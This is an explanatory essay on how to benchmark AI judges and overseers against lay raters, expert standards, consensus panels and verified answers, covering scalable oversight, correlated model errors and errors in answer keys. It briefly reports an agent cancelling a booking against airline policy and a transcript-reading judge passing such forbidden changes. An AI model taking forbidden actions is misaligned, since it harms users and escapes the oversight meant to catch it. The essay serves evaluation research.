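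The written explanations suggest some of what GPT-4 was missing. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it offered a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The researchers found that GPT-4 often overlooked problems like this. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 leaned towards lay tastes because developers train models mostly on lay people's ratings, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

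*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) points to another cause. AI judges in the study agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves, and giving a judge a correct answer written by a person improved that agreement. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked maths much better when given a worked solution. The problem should shrink because newer models can answer more questions, but it is likely to last longest on the hardest ones, where a judge and the model it is marking may well make the same mistake.

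A more recent AI judge has come much closer to experts in another field. In *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), the judge followed a simulated dispute and scored how near the parties were to agreement on each topic. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of two expert annotators, more than double the figure for a non-expert baseline, which must therefore have been below 0.41. A judge with a correlation of only 0.5 would have beaten that baseline comfortably, so the non-expert comparison is nearly useless for telling a good judge from a mediocre one.

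### Testing non-experts against expert answers

Experts are too few to rate everything, but a team can use them to test a method that it will later run without them. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), and researchers now call it sandwiching. The team picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get expert-quality results out of the model without help from the experts. At the end, the team compares these results with the experts' answers to see how close the non-experts came.

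Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried an early version of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with a model that was often wrong while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long passages that they had little time to read. They did better with the model than either they or the model did alone. That is encouraging, but sandwiching measures success against experts' answers, and a person and a model can do better together than either does alone while still falling well short of the experts.

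The method needs little expert time. A team can use a few hundred expert answers to test whether a cheap form of oversight works on one kind of task and, if it does, use it on similar tasks without experts. But the method requires people who are clearly better than the model. Once a model surpasses them, the team can no longer use their answers to tell whether the non-experts got everything right.

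### How to tell who is best

An obvious objection is that teams often cannot identify their best rater. Suppose 20 raters are all right exactly 75 per cent of the time, and the team scores each of them on 50 items. Luck alone will spread their scores, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}} \approx 0.061$$

or about 6 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer will appear to be about 86 per cent accurate. If the team makes that the best human standard, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time will seem to fall short, even though it is better than every one of the raters.

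Real differences in accuracy between raters reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the 20 raters' true accuracy averages 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer will score about 90 per cent but have a true accuracy of about 81 per cent. The most accurate rater will have a true accuracy of about 84 per cent, and will quite often be someone other than the top scorer.

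A second test largely fixes this. The team can use one set of items to choose the best rater and a fresh set to measure that person's accuracy. In the first example, the chosen rater would score about 75 per cent on the new items, which is their true accuracy. Using more items also helps. If each rater judged 500 items, the top scorer among 20 equally accurate raters would appear to be only about 79 per cent accurate.

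Choosing the wrong person matters less than it may seem. If the raters are nearly equal, almost any of them can serve as the comparison, provided the team measures that person's accuracy fairly. If one is much more accurate than the rest, a short test will usually identify them. In the introduction's example, the best rater was right 92 per cent of the time and the next best 80 per cent. On a 50-item test, the second would match or beat the first only about one time in 20.

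This assumes the team has gold labels to score people against. Without them, it may have to rely on job titles, which can be misleading. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues bought a second set of professional translations from another agency and asked professional translators to compare it with the first. When they read whole documents, the translators judged the first set more accurate 64 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. The Microsoft system had fallen short of the first set, but the study found no significant difference in accuracy between the system and the second set.

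Experts also differ in how strict they are. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the harshest of the six professionals rating Chinese-to-English translations gave nearly 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. The harshest rater may have noticed more errors or may have counted more things as errors, and we can't tell which from the totals.

Some fields may have no experts whose judgment is reliably better than other people's. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy where a field has regularities people can learn and they get long practice with feedback. Long-range political forecasting is a well-known case where expertise tends to fail. A political scientist's rating of a ten-year forecast might therefore be no better than anyone else's, in which case holding an AI judge to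 it would only make the test more expensive.

### The best attempt at each task

Some researchers use the best human result on each task as the baseline, which avoids having to choose a best person. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, which measures how well models design experiments in AI research and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each of the eight tasks. People and models worked under the same limits, including 40 hours of computing on one processor, and passed their ideas to the same coding agent, which ran the experiments.

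The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

A baseline made up of the best result on each task may be one that no single person could reach. Each of the 24 experts made one attempt, so the eight best results came from eight different people. If three equally skilled experts had instead each tried all eight tasks, and luck decided who did best on each, a given expert would have had a 1 in 6,561 chance of coming top in all eight.

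The baseline also rises with the number of people who try. If attempts at a task follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. This makes Opus 5.5's result more impressive in one way, because the model beat scores that luck had probably helped raise. But two or three attempts are too few to show what the best researchers in the world could do, and the best of a larger group might well have scored higher.

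A high total score can also hide a weakness. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another model that scored above the baseline, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Such checks would matter a lot in an overseer, whose job is largely to decide whether an apparent result is real.

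*TasteVal* tests models as researchers, and its method is harder to apply to reviewing. Each of its tasks produces a numerical score on hidden test data, so anyone can see which attempt was best. If three experts search a program for security flaws, the one who reports the most may have found the most real flaws or raised the most false alarms. A team could plant known flaws and count how many each reviewer catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, but this would test reviewers only on flaws that somebody had already thought of.

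### What expert standards cost

Expert time can be expensive. In *TasteVal*, a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including wages at $119 an hour, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Some expert work costs much less. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk paid their translators an average of $188.75 to rate 55 documents and 120 sentences, or a little over a dollar per item.

Experts also need to give far fewer ratings to test a judge than to do its job. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking of translation systems needs 951 expert ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At $5 a rating, 3,720 ratings would cost $18,600, while a training run that needed a million would cost $5 million. The expense is therefore a much stronger argument against having experts do all the rating than against using them to set the standard.

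Defenders of an expert standard still have to answer the objection that waiting for an expert-level AI judge can leave a worse human in charge. They could accept an AI judge that beats the present reviewers, publish how far it falls short of experts, and send experts the kinds of cases it handles badly. The expert standard would then no longer determine when the judge may start work, but it would still show how much the judge is missing, which a comparison with tired or untrained reviewers would not.

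### Training judges on expert standards

Developers can also try to close the gap by building expert standards into the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues start by interviewing senior practitioners, who evaluate the same AI answers and explain their reasoning. A small team turns the interview transcripts into explicit standards. A largely separate group of experts then applies these standards to a varied sample of answers to produce the gold labels. Finally, the developers adjust the AI judge until its verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. They keep the standards fixed at this stage so they can't improve the judge's score by redefining what counts as correct.

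Forum AI tested its calibrated judges on AI-written news answers. When experts rated whether answers were neutral, their agreement with each other was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha. The judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, a measure that falls below 1 when a judge misses cases or flags the wrong ones. The two figures are on different scales, so they don't show that the judge agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. More usefully, the calibrated judges did substantially better than uncalibrated leading models on every measure of source quality. However, Forum AI was testing its own method, and news is only one field.

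The developers stop adjusting a judge when its agreement with the experts stops improving or is about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. The second condition is still the typical human standard, but applied to experts. A judge that meets it may be as good as an ordinary expert, but to match the best one, the developers would need to know who was right each time the experts disagreed. Forum AI has a senior expert decide ordinary disputes and sends deeper disagreements to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree.

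## The case for matching a consensus panel

The expert standard is hard to apply when nobody can tell which rater is best, and a panel avoids that problem. In the introduction's example, five raters who were right between 60 and 92 per cent of the time reached 90.9 per cent by majority vote, about one percentage point below the best rater. People who favour this standard would have several ordinary raters judge the same test items, combine their ratings, and require the AI judge to match the combined verdict.

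### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

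If voters judge independently and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with every pair of voters added to an odd-sized panel and approaches 1. When raters are each right 75 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84.4 per cent of the time in a panel of three, 89.6 per cent in a panel of five and 96.6 per cent in a panel of eleven.

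If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the panel worse. Eleven people who each have a 40 per cent chance of being right will reach the right verdict only about 25 per cent of the time. This can happen with faults that only a specialist would notice. A panel of lay people might be right on 75 per cent of items overall but on only 40 per cent of the specialist ones. Enlarging it would raise its overall score but make it less likely to catch those faults.

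The independence condition is harder to meet. It requires that, for any given right answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. Raters who all read the same misleading answer probably won't meet it.

### Weighting votes without gold labels

A simple vote counts the 60 per cent rater as much as the 92 per cent one. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how reliable each rater is from the ratings alone. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority vote. It then works out how often each rater gave each label when the provisional answer was "yes" and when it was "no". With those rates it recalculates the probability of each possible answer $t$ to item $i$:

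$$P(t \mid \text{votes on } i) \propto \pi_t \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{t,\,v_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of items whose true answer is $t$, $v_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s vote, and $\theta^{(j)}_{t,v}$ is that rater's estimated chance of voting $v$ when the truth is $t$. The new probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This gives more influence to raters who often side with the emerging consensus and less to those who vote erratically.

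In the simplest case, where both answers are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both, this means weighting each vote by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The five raters' weights would be 0.41, 0.85, 1.10, 1.39 and 2.44. The best rater's verdict stands unless the 70, 75 and 80 per cent raters all disagree with it, and the 60 per cent rater never changes the outcome. If errors are independent and the method estimates each rater's reliability correctly, the weighted vote is right 94.0 per cent of the time, two points better than the best rater. This is probably the best argument for the panel standard, because the method needs no gold labels or expert.

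### When the whole panel is wrong together

Now suppose all five raters fail on the same 5 per cent of items but keep their overall accuracies. The simple vote still scores about 89.9 per cent, only a point lower than before, and the weighted vote scores about 92.7 per cent. But if new members also fail on those items, a panel of any size can score at most 95 per cent.

The Dawid–Skene method can't find these items because all five raters agree on them, so it treats the wrong answers as almost certainly correct. It also counts those answers in the raters' favour, and so overestimates each rater's accuracy by roughly five percentage points.

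### The majority vote as the ceiling

A panel standard also limits how high a good judge can score. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the highest possible score on their alternative annotator test, which leaves out one annotator at a time, by always giving the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the average.

For labels, the judge, which gives the majority label, never does worse than the person left out for comparison. If that person voted with the majority, they and the judge gave the same label, so they tie. If the person chose another label, at least as many annotators chose the majority label as chose theirs. Leaving the person out removes one vote for their label, so the judge matches more of the remaining annotators than they do. For numerical ratings, the argument uses the fact that the average has the smallest total squared distance from all the ratings.

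A judge more accurate than the panel can't score higher than this, and it may score lower. Suppose there are two possible labels and five annotators, and the judge gives the correct label when the majority is wrong. If the majority is 3–2, the judge loses nothing, because every comparison ends in a tie. If it is 4–1, the judge loses to four of the five annotators, and if the panel is unanimous, it loses to all of them. If the annotators' errors are independent, four or more of them are wrong together on only about 1 per cent of items, so a perfect judge would lose very little. If all five make the same mistake on 5 per cent of items, it would lose to every annotator on those items.

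Scoring a judge by how often it matches the majority label is harsher. A perfect judge would match the majority label of the original five raters 90.9 per cent of the time, while a judge that copied all the panel's mistakes would match it 100 per cent of the time.

Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better annotators, for example by counting an experienced dermatologist's opinion more than an intern's. The weights could come from a qualification test or from the researchers' own assessment. This would bring the ceiling closer to the experts' judgement.

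### Voting, discussion and adjudication

A panel's judgments can be averaged instead of put to a vote. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2026), Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues had 15 counselling experts score 18 simulated sessions. The experts worked separately, without a session to align their scoring, and the researchers averaged the eight to ten ratings each simulated session received. They describe the average as a professional comparison standard, not an error-free answer key. Working separately helps keep the experts' errors independent, but an expert who notices something decisive cannot tell the others.

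In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time when they talked cases over, far more than when they worked alone. Some of that increase probably came from people spotting each other's mistakes, but some may have come from people giving way to a confident colleague. The agreement figure would look the same either way.

Adjudication sends only the disagreements to another judge. Suppose three raters who are each right 75 per cent of the time pass every split decision to an expert who is right 92 per cent of the time. With independent errors, the result is right 93.9 per cent of the time, against 84.4 for a simple vote and 92 for the expert alone. But the expert would have to decide 56 per cent of the items and would never see the ones on which all three raters made the same mistake. The team would also have to choose the expert, so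 it would still need to know who is best.

### How stable is a panel of three?

Many teams use only three people. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), six software engineers and computer science researchers compared pairs of conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. They formed two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs, choosing the conversation that was friendlier, clearer or better at solving the customer's problem. Agreement between two members of the same panel ranged from 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 51 per cent of the votes were unanimous. The second panel agreed less than the first, but it judged different pairs, so the difference could be due to either the people or the pairs.

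Average agreement was 67.6 per cent. If the raters were equally good and made independent errors, each was right about 80 per cent of the time and the majority about 89 per cent. A second panel of three equally good people would then overturn roughly one verdict in five. (Shared errors would make the verdicts look more stable than this without making them more accurate.)

Chang and colleagues checked their software's labels against the majority votes. After filtering, the labels matched the votes 84.6 per cent of the time. If the votes were right only about 89 per cent of the time, even perfect labels would have matched them only about 89 per cent of the time, so the software may have been more accurate than the 84.6 per cent figure suggests.

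### Judges that agree with people more than people do

A good AI judge might agree with each member of a panel more often than the members agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) looked for such models. Three expert annotators and 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and gave each full, partial or no credit.

The researchers first dropped models whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36. They then put each model in a group with the three people and calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair. They expressed the result as

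$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where $\kappa_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average kappa with the people, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. They called 23 models with $z$ between −1 and 1 "human-like" and four models with $z$ above 1 "super-consistent".

The four models were only slightly ahead, with kappas from 0.804 to 0.813 against an average of 0.801 between people. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and when the researchers raised the cutoff from 1 to 1.5, all four models were classified as human-like. The annotators had also trained on model examples and attended weekly evaluation sessions, which probably made them agree more than untrained raters would and may have taught them some of the same mistakes.

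Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the four models are more consistent because they find correct answers more reliably than any one person, or because they miss subtleties that lead people to disagree for good reasons.

Agreement with a panel can't show whether a judge is right or is repeating the panel's mistakes. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 68 per cent of items. A perfect judge would agree with each rater on 80 per cent, and a judge that always gave the panel's majority vote, mistakes included, would agree with each on 84 per cent. Both judges would look super-consistent, the second more so. Han and colleagues propose testing such models on synthetic data where the right answer is beyond dispute.

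### Panels of AI judges

If panels of people work, a panel of AI judges seems an obvious next step, because extra votes from models are cheap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) notes an earlier finding that a panel of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge. But Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors, and several studies have found that models make many of the same ones.

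Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

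Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability, then measured how much models from different developers within each group agreed beyond what their accuracies alone would predict. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The researchers warn that this could weaken AI juries and leave the overseer with the same blind spots as the models it checks.

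Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67 per cent of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that it caused the higher marks.

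Kohli estimated what such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\rho$, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

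The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent if its members' errors had been independent. Its best member scored 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

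In Kohli's study, though, an "error" means disagreeing with most of the 100 people. All nine models did so on 51 of the 1,000 items, and they may have shared either a misreading or a reasonable interpretation that most people missed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises a similar doubt. It found no panel of AI judges that reliably beat its most accurate member on any of seven sets of items. It also examined 83 confident errors by a decision model called Jev. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models matched Jev's, but some of the 83 labels could be wrong.

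Using stronger models doesn't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a set of comparisons with reference labels.

| Panel | Average judge | Majority vote | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% | 1.6 |
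| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Six leading models (the two rows above) | 89% | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| All eleven | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models brought in more independent information, yet the mixed panel of eleven was still less accurate than those three alone. (It did come first on a second dataset, about safety, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0.)

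Wrong reference labels could explain part of the overlap. Suppose 2 per cent of the labels are wrong and the judges' real errors are independent. For judges with a 92 per cent score, the wrong labels alone would produce an error correlation of about 0.2, because accurate judges disagree with the same wrong labels. For judges with a 63 per cent score, the effect would be less than 0.01. The correlation among the three top judges was 0.56, so wrong labels would have to be much more common than 2 per cent to explain all of it.

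A panel of AI judges can't correct a bias that all its members share. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, four AI judges scored the counselling sessions on a scale from 1 to 5, and all rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points. The average of the four would still be 1.5 points above the experts' rating, further off than the strictest judge alone. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), increasing a jury from one to five copies of a small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

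Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share, and then to choose a voting rule. When they tried their selection procedure on eight outside datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time.

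## The case for measuring against verified answers

Ordinary raters, experts and panels all make mistakes, and a judge scored against their labels loses marks whenever it is right and they are wrong. To avoid this, people who favour verified answers would score the judge against facts established without relying on a rater's opinion. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a team that plants an error in a document knows where it is.

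A score against facts like these also means the same thing whichever raters a team employs. The judge can score 100 per cent even if no person could, and any shortfall is the judge's own error rate.

### Why agreement fails for good judges

Suppose a team has yes-or-no labels that are 80 per cent accurate and wants to choose between two judges. Judge A is right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the labels' errors. It agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its agreement is

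$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77$$

Judge B is right 85 per cent of the time and errs only where the labels err. It agrees with the 80 per cent of labels that are right and with another 15 per cent where it makes the same mistake, so it agrees with the labels 95 per cent of the time.

A team that chose by agreement score would pick judge B, with 95 against 77, and get three times as many errors. More labels of the same quality would only make those two scores more precise.

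A small number of verified answers would show which judge is more accurate. On 200 of them, judge A should get about 190 right and judge B about 170, a difference of more than three standard errors. The team could save effort by verifying only the items on which the judges disagree. If the judges' errors are independent, they will disagree on 18.5 per cent of the items, and judge A will be right on more than three-quarters of those.

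### Errors in the answer key

Published datasets do contain labels about this unreliable. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Four language models, including GPT-4, relabelled 160 items from each dataset, and the researchers combined their verdicts. Where the combined verdict contradicted the original label, two experts judged the item separately without seeing the label or the verdict, then discussed the cases on which they differed. The discussion raised their agreement from 76 to 93 per cent. The study found errors in 6 to 21 per cent of the original labels, depending on the dataset.

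The models' confidence was a good indicator of human error. When they were more than 95 per cent confident in a label that contradicted the original, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time. At lower confidence the models were often wrong, and overall the experts sided with them on a little under half of the disputed labels. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73 to 83 per cent and moved a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, from second place to eighth out of nine.

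The two experts co-wrote the paper, so they were testing their own method. They judged blind, which limits how far that could have swayed them, but outside experts would have been more convincing. The procedure was also one-sided, because the experts rechecked only the items where the models and the label disagreed. Items that both got wrong kept their wrong labels, so the true error rates in these samples are probably higher. The models had already been marked wrong on every rechecked item, so a correction could only raise their combined score.

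Having specialists write the questions doesn't guarantee a sound answer key either. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers use to compare leading models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert review of the exam, in which several models also attempted each question as a cross-check. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The reviewers repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer was wrong.

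Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit the physics part of the same exam. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47.3 per cent on the original 202 questions and 78.7 per cent on the corrected set of 116. But the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and they removed the flawed ones. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would by itself raise its score from 47.3 to 82.3 per cent, so the new score depends heavily on whether those questions were flawed. The audit also could not catch cases where the model had earned a mark by matching a mistake in the answer key.

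The same team's work on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, is harder to dismiss. They had no access to the official solutions, so they derived their own. Before they changed any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 challenges they audited, against a published 32.3 per cent on all 70. Even if it had failed all 14 others, it would have scored 66 per cent overall, so most of the gap must come from the marking.

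Automatic marking can go wrong in simple ways. On a question about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the key gave $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the benchmark's marking program gave no credit because it compared how the expressions were written.

An answer isn't verified just because it appears in an answer key. A physicist's worked solution is still an expert's judgement, though it is much more reliable if a second physicist derives the same result independently. Software can also pass all its tests and still contain a bug that none of them covers. Such gaps matter more once a developer trains a model to pass the tests.

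### How many verified answers a judge can save

Good verification is expensive, so a natural economy is to verify a few answers and let an AI judge mark the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. They start from judge bias, the difference between the score a judge gives a model and the score the model deserves. If the model gets a share $b$ of answers right, and the judge accepts a share $p$ of its correct answers and rejects a share $q$ of its wrong ones, the bias is

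$$\text{JB} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

The first term is the wrong answers that the judge accepts and the second is the correct answers that it rejects.

The bias can change how models rank only if it differs between them, and it can differ a great deal even when the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose one model is right 80 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent, and the judge marks 90 per cent of each model's answers correctly. If its mistakes on the weaker model are all wrong answers accepted, and its mistakes on the stronger model are all correct answers rejected, the weaker model scores 90 per cent and the stronger one 75.

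If a judge agrees with the truth at rate $r$, the score it gives a model can be too high or too low by up to $1-r$. Its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only if they differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 20 points in this example. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so a judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99 per cent of the time to guarantee the right order.

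The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the models it marks. Suppose a judge's own yes-or-no answers serve as the key, and it is right on 80 questions out of 100. A model that is right on the same 80 and five others contradicts the key five times and scores 95. A model that is right on the same 80 and 15 others scores 85, because each further correct answer lowers the score by one mark. Real models don't improve this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was 79 per cent accurate on the question set MMLU, to mark the ten top-scoring models on that set, the ranking was badly scrambled.

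A team can remove the bias by checking a random sample of the judge's marks. It takes the judge's average mark over a large number of answers and adds the average difference between the true mark and the judge's mark in the sample. The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the true marks and the judge's. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with random sampling and right-or-wrong marks, no unbiased method can stretch the verified labels by more than a factor of

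$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Their main theorem shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half for a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. Even unlimited marks from such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of verified labels needed.

There is a fairly short way to see why. Let the model be wrong on a share $e$ of answers, let the judge reject a share $r$, and let $x$ be the share that are both wrong and rejected. The judge's mistakes are its false alarms, $r - x$, plus its misses, $e - x$. If these add up to at least $e$, then $r$ is at least $2x$, which means that at least half of the judge's rejections are false alarms. The squared correlation works out as

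$$\rho^2 = \frac{x/r - e}{1-e} \times \frac{x/e - r}{1-r}$$

For a judge that does better than chance, the first fraction is at most $x/r$, and so at most one half. The second is at most $x/e$, which can't exceed 1. Their product is therefore at most one half.

So a team that needed 1,000 verified labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench using right-or-wrong marks, the possible saving was less than half the labels, and often much less, except when leading models marked a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

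The limit applies only where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If checking is much easier, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model, and the possible saving in labels grows in proportion. A judge with a quarter as many mistakes as the model could cut the labels needed by up to a factor of eight. The theorem also applies to people, so using crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they mark can't save more than half of the verified labels either.

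### Correcting a judge's score

Many teams simply report the share of answers that their judge accepted. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. With $p$ and $q$ as before, and $m$ for the share of answers the judge accepts, the corrected score is

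$$\frac{m + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

If a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time scores 60 per cent, which the formula corrects to 50. Before correction, a model that is always wrong still scores 30 per cent. The judge also narrows the gap between models, since two that are right 40 and 60 per cent of the time score 54 and 66.

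To use the formula, a team has to estimate $p$ and $q$ from a calibration set, meaning answers that have both a true label and a mark from the judge. These estimates add uncertainty. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the corrected score for the model that is right half the time has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, however many answers the judge marks. If the team used the same 200 labels to check the model's answers directly, without the judge, the margin would be about 7 points.

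A more accurate judge reverses this. If it is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers, it has to be right more than about 85 per cent of the time to be worth using, and that is in the most favourable case, when the model is right half the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1 mini cleared the bar. (The "true" labels on Chatbot Arena are users' votes, so the correction there recovers what users would have said, right or wrong.)

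The judge is much more worthwhile if a team can calibrate it once and then use it on many models. Whether that is safe depends on whether the judge's error rates stay the same from model to model. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that they do, though it still works when a new model gets more or fewer answers right. Dorner and colleagues let the rates differ. Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes, and the judge rejects only half of its wrong answers instead of 70 per cent. If the model is right half the time, its raw score is 70 and its corrected score is 67, which is still 17 points too high. Newer models probably do make subtler mistakes, so it seems wise to check at least some answers from each one.

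Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, proved that a judge's right-or-wrong marks are enough to rank models correctly without any verified answers, provided the judge has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. The scores themselves may still be far off. With three or more grades, the ranking is no longer guaranteed, because different patterns of judge error can produce the same marks from models whose true order is reversed. Even unlimited data may then not reveal which model is better.

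### Work that has no answer key

The main objection to this standard is that most oversight work has no verified answers to measure against. A company uses an overseer because nobody has checked the work yet, and it may never find out which of the overseer's verdicts were wrong.

A judge can look dependable in such work without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines how AI agents handled 2,160 simulated requests from airline and shop customers, using a benchmark that supplied the correct final state of the company's database. A judge that read the transcripts gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it marked the same one twice, but it agreed with the database check only 56.2 per cent of the time. In one case, an agent cancelled a booking against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. Human annotators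 confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this kind, and the judge passed at least 10 of them.

A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether each request should have changed the database with whether it did. But the rule relied on the benchmark's answer key for which requests should have led to a change, and a real airline would not have that key. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies share many of their errors, so asking more judges wouldn't make up for the missing key.

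Supporters of verified answers can reply that a team should test its judge on cases with known answers before using it where there are none. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built a test for this purpose. They took difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time and paired correct answers with incorrect ones, which produced 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't do well just by preferring one model's style.

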